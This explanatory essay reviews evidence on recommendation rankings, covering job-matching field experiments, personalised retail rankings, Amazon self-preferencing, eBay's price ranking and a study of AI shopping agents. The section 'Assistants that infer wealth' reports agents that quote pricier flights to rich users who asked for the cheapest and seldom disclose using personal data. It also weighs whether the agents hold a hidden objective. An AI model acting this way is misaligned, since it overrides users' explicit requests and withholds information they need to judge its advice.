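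People who use an algorithmic feed aren't always the heavier users. In the 2023 experiment on X, people who had been using the chronological feed visited slightly more often than those who had been using the algorithmic one. They also used X more for news, where the latest post often matters most, so the better feed may depend on why a person opens the app.

A poll about feeds in general misses this. Respondents also have to compare a feed they use every day with one that many of them have rarely tried, since the algorithmic feed is usually the default. Only 24% of the participants on X had been using the chronological feed, which they had to select themselves. Some people who tell pollsters they prefer it may never have looked for the setting, and others may have tried it and switched back.

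## Evidence from shops, job sites and AI assistants

Shops and job sites provide firmer evidence of what people want than polls about which feed they prefer. Buying something costs money and applying for a job takes effort, while people risk nothing by answering a poll. Researchers can also use prices and hiring rates to roughly estimate the value of a recommendation.

### A good job or a likely one

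Suppose an application costs a jobseeker 0.5 in time and effort, and three vacancies are open (the numbers are invented).

| Job | Gain if hired | Chance of being hired | Expected gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum curator | 100 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Office manager | 40 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Warehouse packer | 5 | 30% | 1.0 |

Ranking by preference puts the curator's job first, and ranking by hiring chances puts the packer's job first, but the office manager's job is the best one to apply for. Predicting applications doesn't solve the problem either. All three jobs are worth applying for, so a sensible jobseeker would apply for them all, and the applications would not show which job was worth most.

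*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) tested this reasoning in two field experiments with France Travail, the French public employment service. Jobseekers who opened an emailed link saw ten vacancies chosen by a randomly assigned algorithm. The first experiment, in March 2022, had 18,947 participants and the second, in June 2023, had 30,973.

The first experiment started with two algorithms for ranking vacancies. The preference algorithm scored vacancies against the criteria each jobseeker had registered, with two-thirds of the weight on occupation and skills and less than 7% on wages. The hiring algorithm was a neural network trained on past hires. Their rankings differed widely. In a comparison using 18,873 transport and logistics vacancies, the hiring algorithm's top-ranked vacancy for the median jobseeker was 381st on the preference list, and the preference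 algorithm's top-ranked vacancy was 3,093rd on the hiring list.

Three further algorithms mixed the two rankings. The even mix got the most clicks and the highest ratings. Jobseekers clicked on 4.9% of its vacancies, compared with 4.7% for ranking by hiring chances alone and 4.2% for ranking by preferences alone. But its lead in clicks over ranking by hiring chances alone was well within the margin of error, so the experiment is better evidence against ranking by preferences alone than for mixing.

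For the second experiment, the researchers trained one algorithm to predict applications. They also built Vadore.2, which predicts hires but takes account of the jobseeker's criteria and predicted applications as well.

### How close the best ranking came

To compare the algorithms, Bied and colleagues needed a measure of welfare. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is the chance that they apply, times the chance that they are then hired, times the average gain from the job for those who apply. Nobody observes that gain. The researchers assume that individual tastes follow a particular bell-shaped distribution (the logistic), which lets them infer the gain from how often people apply. If a is the chance of applying and h is the chance that an application succeeds, then:

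welfare index = h × [−ln(1 − a)]

They estimated a and h from half of the participants in the second experiment and scored the algorithms on the other half, repeating this for 500 random splits. To find the optimum, they identified the ten vacancies with the highest index for each person, out of all those available.

| Algorithm | Chance of applying | Chance an application succeeds | Welfare index (× 10,000) | Share of optimum |
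|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | 0.25% | 0.43% | 0.32 | 24% |
| Hiring, standard method | 0.49% | 1.14% | 0.83 | 61% |
| Hiring, neural network | 0.44% | 1.38% | 0.85 | 63% |
| Vadore.2 mixed with stated criteria | 0.55% | 1.54% | 0.99 | 73% |
| Applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 1.12 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 1.22 | 91% |
| Estimated optimum | 0.66% | 1.94% | 1.35 | 100% |

The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers estimated the optimum from the scores of the algorithms they were testing. Only Vadore.2's score clearly predicted whether an application would succeed, so the optimum was bound to resemble Vadore.2's choices. An algorithm with better predictions might reveal a higher optimum.

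The index is also a weak measure of how good the jobs are. When a is as low as 0.6%, −ln(1 − a) is almost equal to a, so the index is almost exactly the chance that showing the vacancy leads to a hire. By this index, Vadore.2 should produce nearly four times as many hires as the stated criteria. The recorded hiring rates were practically the same, but the published rates imply only about 30 hires in the whole experiment, far too few to test the prediction.

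The model also leaves out competition between jobseekers. If an algorithm sends the same vacancy to fifty people, usually at most one of them will get it, so the chance of success that made the vacancy look attractive will fall.

France Travail does not sell adverts, so the poor result for stated criteria can't be due to a conflict of interest. The criteria were an incomplete proxy because they left out whether the employer would accept the applicant. A ranking based on behaviour did much better, but applications are an unusually good kind of behaviour to learn from because few people apply on impulse.

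### What shoppers gain from personalised rankings

In a shop, researchers can estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Someone who would have paid up to 300 for a chair and buys it for 220 has a surplus of 80.

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov used a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers personalised rankings and others the same list of bestsellers. Those shown personalised rankings looked at more products and bought more. The researchers then used a model of shoppers' searches to infer the objective of the retailer's ranking. Roughly, if two products appeal equally to a shopper and the one with the higher profit margin tends to rank higher, the ranking gives some weight to profit.

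The retailer's ranking gave weight to profit, but personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially compared with a bestseller list. A platform can therefore pursue its own interests and still leave users better off than a simple alternative would. However, shoppers might have gained more from a ranking with no weight on profit.

Two other studies suggest that the conflict between profit and shoppers' interests can be small. Greminger (2022) estimated that rankings designed to maximise revenue leave consumers only slightly worse off than rankings designed for their benefit. *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* used data from the travel site Expedia to design a ranking that maximised consumer surplus, and found that this ranking would also have earned more revenue than Expedia's own.

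That ranking promotes "diamonds in the rough", products that are much better than they look in search results. Suppose one hotel looks like an 8 out of 10 and is an 8, while another looks like a 5 and is a 9. Shoppers would click on the first hotel wherever it appeared, but few would discover the second unless it was near the top. If the estimates are right, Expedia's ranking fell short because it missed chances to help both sides, not because it betrayed its customers.

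These results can change once sellers respond. Kaye estimated that personalised hotel rankings would raise consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion, if prices stayed the same. Once hotels adjusted their prices, consumers would lose 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion. A likely reason is that a hotel can charge more when the people who see it are mostly those who already like that kind of hotel. This price effect could easily go undetected in an experiment that personalises rankings for only some customers, because sellers usually charge both groups the same price.

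### When an average rating is enough

Many shops also show everyone the same star ratings. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested when such ratings help, in an experiment with 2,279 online participants. Each could buy one of two pop-culture quizzes, which paid for correct answers, or choose a safe task with a fixed payment. In some markets, one quiz was easier for everybody, while in others one quiz suited people over 50 and the other people under 30.

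In the markets with ratings, participants arrived one at a time, in groups of 30, and saw the ratings left by earlier members of their group. The table compares the earnings of the last 15 people in each group, who saw the most ratings, with those of people who had no ratings or recommendations.

| Information shown | Tastes | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | Shared | +£0.43 |
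| Average ratings | Differing | −£0.04 (not significant) |
| Average ratings, hidden until a quiz had five | Differing | −£0.05 (not significant) |
| Ratings by the participant's own age group | Differing | +£0.35 |
| Personal recommendation | Differing | +£0.31 |

When tastes were shared, ratings raised the share of buyers who chose the easier quiz from 32% to 73%. When tastes differed, ratings helped some people at the expense of others. Younger participants earned £0.77 more for each star by which the younger people's quiz outscored the other. Older participants seemed to lose, but that estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Each market tended to favour one quiz, and which one it favoured depended partly on who had arrived first.

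In practice, the personal recommendation sent everyone to the quiz for their age group. Nine in ten people followed it. But those who bought the right quiz on its recommendation earned £0.40 less than those who bought the right quiz after seeing their own age group's ratings. The researchers suspect that the algorithm pushed some people into buying a quiz when the safe task would have suited them better. It had learned only from people who chose to buy, and it never recommended the safe task. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

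When tastes differ, ratings from similar people can therefore work as well as personal recommendations, but this requires knowing which people are similar. The researchers designed the quizzes around age, whereas a shop would have to discover the relevant groups itself, and these could differ between novels and shoes.

### Amazon's own products

Unlike the researchers in the quiz experiment, Amazon has products of its own to promote, because it sells its own brands alongside its rivals'. Its ranking matters a great deal to sellers. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) reports that Farronato and colleagues used a browser extension to record what shoppers saw and did on Amazon, and found that shoppers seldom looked past the first couple of results.

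Farronato and colleagues also found that Amazon's own brands ranked higher than products with similar observable features. This could be favouritism, but the ranking may also reflect information that the researchers didn't have, such as return rates. Lee and Musolff studied whose offer Amazon features when several sellers list the same item. They found that Amazon's choices favoured its own offers, but found no clear evidence that this harmed shoppers, partly because many shoppers also prefer to buy from Amazon.

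The evidence that Amazon favours itself is thus stronger than the evidence that this harms shoppers. The 63% loss calculated for Amazon earlier doesn't establish harm, because it depends on an assumption about Amazon's aims. A more direct test is to change the ranking and see what people buy. Farronato and colleagues later did something like this, replacing some of shoppers' search results with products from further down the list.

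### Who gained when eBay put low prices first

On 19 May 2011, eBay replaced a ranking based mainly on quality with one based mainly on price. In *Platform Design with Lemons*, Yang and Zhai examined how this affected sellers of one product, the video game Halo: Reach. They separated sellers eBay had certified as "top-rated", based on sales and customer feedback, from those it had not.

| | Before | After |
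|---|---|---|
| Average list price, certified sellers | $39.15 | $40.18 |
| Average list price, uncertified sellers | $39.84 | $37.05 |
| Listings by certified sellers | 44 | 58 |
| Listings by uncertified sellers | 226 | 160 |
| Uncertified sellers' share of views | 62% | 77% |
| Uncertified sellers' share of purchases | 67% | 73% |
| Average price paid | $34.56 | $33.30 |

Their model explains the pattern as a form of adverse selection. Under the quality ranking, poor sellers without a certificate had a reason to charge as much as good ones, so buyers couldn't judge quality from prices. Under the price ranking, poor sellers with low costs could undercut good ones and take the top places. Good sellers without a certificate lost the most, because quality no longer raised their ranking and they couldn't afford to compete on price. Certified sellers could gain, because their nearest competitors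 now looked worse.

The figures fit this account. Uncertified sellers cut their prices by $2.79 on average. Dinerstein, Einav and colleagues, in *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce*, put retail margins on eBay at about 10%. That is roughly $4 on a game like this one, so a $2.79 cut would take most of the profit on a sale. Uncertified sellers' share of views also rose much more than their share of purchases, as one would expect if buyers became warier of cheap listings.

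But this compares two periods, without a group of sellers unaffected by the change. Video games usually get cheaper as they age, and some sellers may have earned a certificate over the summer rather than left. The data also don't show the quality of what buyers received, so it isn't clear that they were better off for paying $1.27 less. The case does illustrate a drawback of rules that are easy to check. Anyone can verify that the cheapest listing comes first, but such a rule rewards the sellers who skimp most on quality to lower their prices.

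### Assistants that infer wealth

In the simulations of shopping agents described earlier, the agent had to guard against exaggeration by platforms, but the simulations assumed that the agent itself was loyal to the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested that loyalty by having 13 AI models from four families recommend flights, health insurance plans and computer science PhD programmes in about 325,000 trials.

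Each category had a fixed list of 200 options. The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five two-way traits, such as rich or poor and healthy or chronically ill. Depending on the trial, an agent could look up a user's profile or read their emails, and then had to recommend five options. Rich and poor users made identical requests, so any consistent difference in the prices of the recommendations came from what the agent knew about them.

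Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every category with reliable results. The table shows the gap between rich and poor users for three of the models. The first two columns average over all kinds of request, including those for comfort and for low prices.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, when asked for the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $20 |
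| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $21 |

The effect averaged 0.85 standard deviations across the three categories for Claude Opus 4.8, the largest of any model, and 0.33 for GPT-5. The agents recommended flights to rich users that cost $85 more than those they recommended without any personal information, and flights to poor users that cost $51 less.

Agents could act on a user's wealth without looking it up. When they could read only emails, the gap for flights was about a third as large on average, and it disappeared when they could read only the subject lines. Blocking the financial part of the profile nearly eliminated the gap, but blocking other parts did not and sometimes widened it. For example, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month when it had no access to the user's employment information.

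The higher prices may have suited some of the rich users. The more expensive options were mostly better, such as direct flights or insurance with a lower deductible, and many people who can afford a direct flight want one. But that doesn't justify the gap when users asked for the cheapest flight, where Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones. The agents had to list five flights, so the averages had to exceed the lowest fare of $91, but they didn't have to differ by $208 between users who made the same request. Agents rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

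When users set a limit of $200 instead of asking for the "cheapest" option, the gap almost vanished for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may read "cheapest" as cheapest for someone with this user's income, and that "under $200" is much harder to reinterpret in this way.

### A learned pattern or a hidden objective

Nobody in the experiment paid the agents a commission, and the instructions did not mention sellers' profits. Still, the results resemble those of a salesperson on commission, who would also show expensive flights to the rich and cheap ones to people who might otherwise buy nothing. The monopolist that knew its customers' types used information about Asha and Ben in much the same way. Priyanshu and colleagues do not assume that the models have intentions or an objective of their own.

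The models more likely learned this pattern from human writing, in which rich people tend to fly business class and poor people look for bargains. That would explain why models from different companies treated the users so similarly. The correlations between the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models' recommendations for individual users ranged from 0.74 to 0.95. But the study did not examine the models' inner workings, so it can't rule out that some part of their training rewarded expensive recommendations.

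Adding pairs of identical flights at different prices could test this. A model that had learned to raise sellers' revenue would have a reason to recommend the more expensive flight in each pair, but a model that associates wealth with comfort would not.

Under either explanation, information is hidden from the user. A user who sees five flights doesn't know which cheaper ones the agent left out, or that an email about their pension affected the choice. But the economic models in the earlier sections attribute bad advice to the adviser's interests, and here the adviser may have none. In that case, paying the agent differently would not improve its advice, but restricting its data or giving it a numerical limit might. This distinction could fade if a company began to earn commission on its assistant's recommendations, because it would then have little reason to correct a pattern that happened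 to raise its income.

### Findings that apply to feeds without prices

The estimates of consumer surplus don't transfer to feeds. If a shopper pays $300 for a chair and knows what they are buying, the chair is worth at least that much to them, but a user can spend forty minutes on a moreish feed without it being worth the time.

The job experiments' encouraging result for predicted behaviour also needs careful interpretation. Behaviour and welfare were nearly the same there because applications were so rare. At an application rate a of 50%, −ln(1 − a) is 0.69, so the index would be 39% higher than the chance of a hire, and ranking by hires would undervalue the jobs people wanted most. Bied and colleagues warn that the gap may be larger where recommendations strongly affect what people do, and feeds are designed to have that effect.

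The quiz experiment transfers more easily, because a count of likes also combines the reactions of people with different tastes. A post that delights cyclists and bores everyone else may get few likes overall, and how far it spreads may depend on whether cyclists saw it first. Likes from people with similar tastes would be a better guide to what a user will enjoy.

Creators on a free feed can also react much as sellers do. They can't raise their prices when a ranking brings them a devoted audience, but they can add sponsored messages, make their videos longer or post less carefully.

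Feeds may also have the AI agents' problem with vague requests. A request for "less politics" lets the system decide how much less a particular user would like, which a limit of three political posts a day would prevent. The agents' use of emails also suggests that rules limiting the data a ranking can use may not work, since a platform barred from recording a user's loneliness could still infer it from what they watch at 2 a.m.
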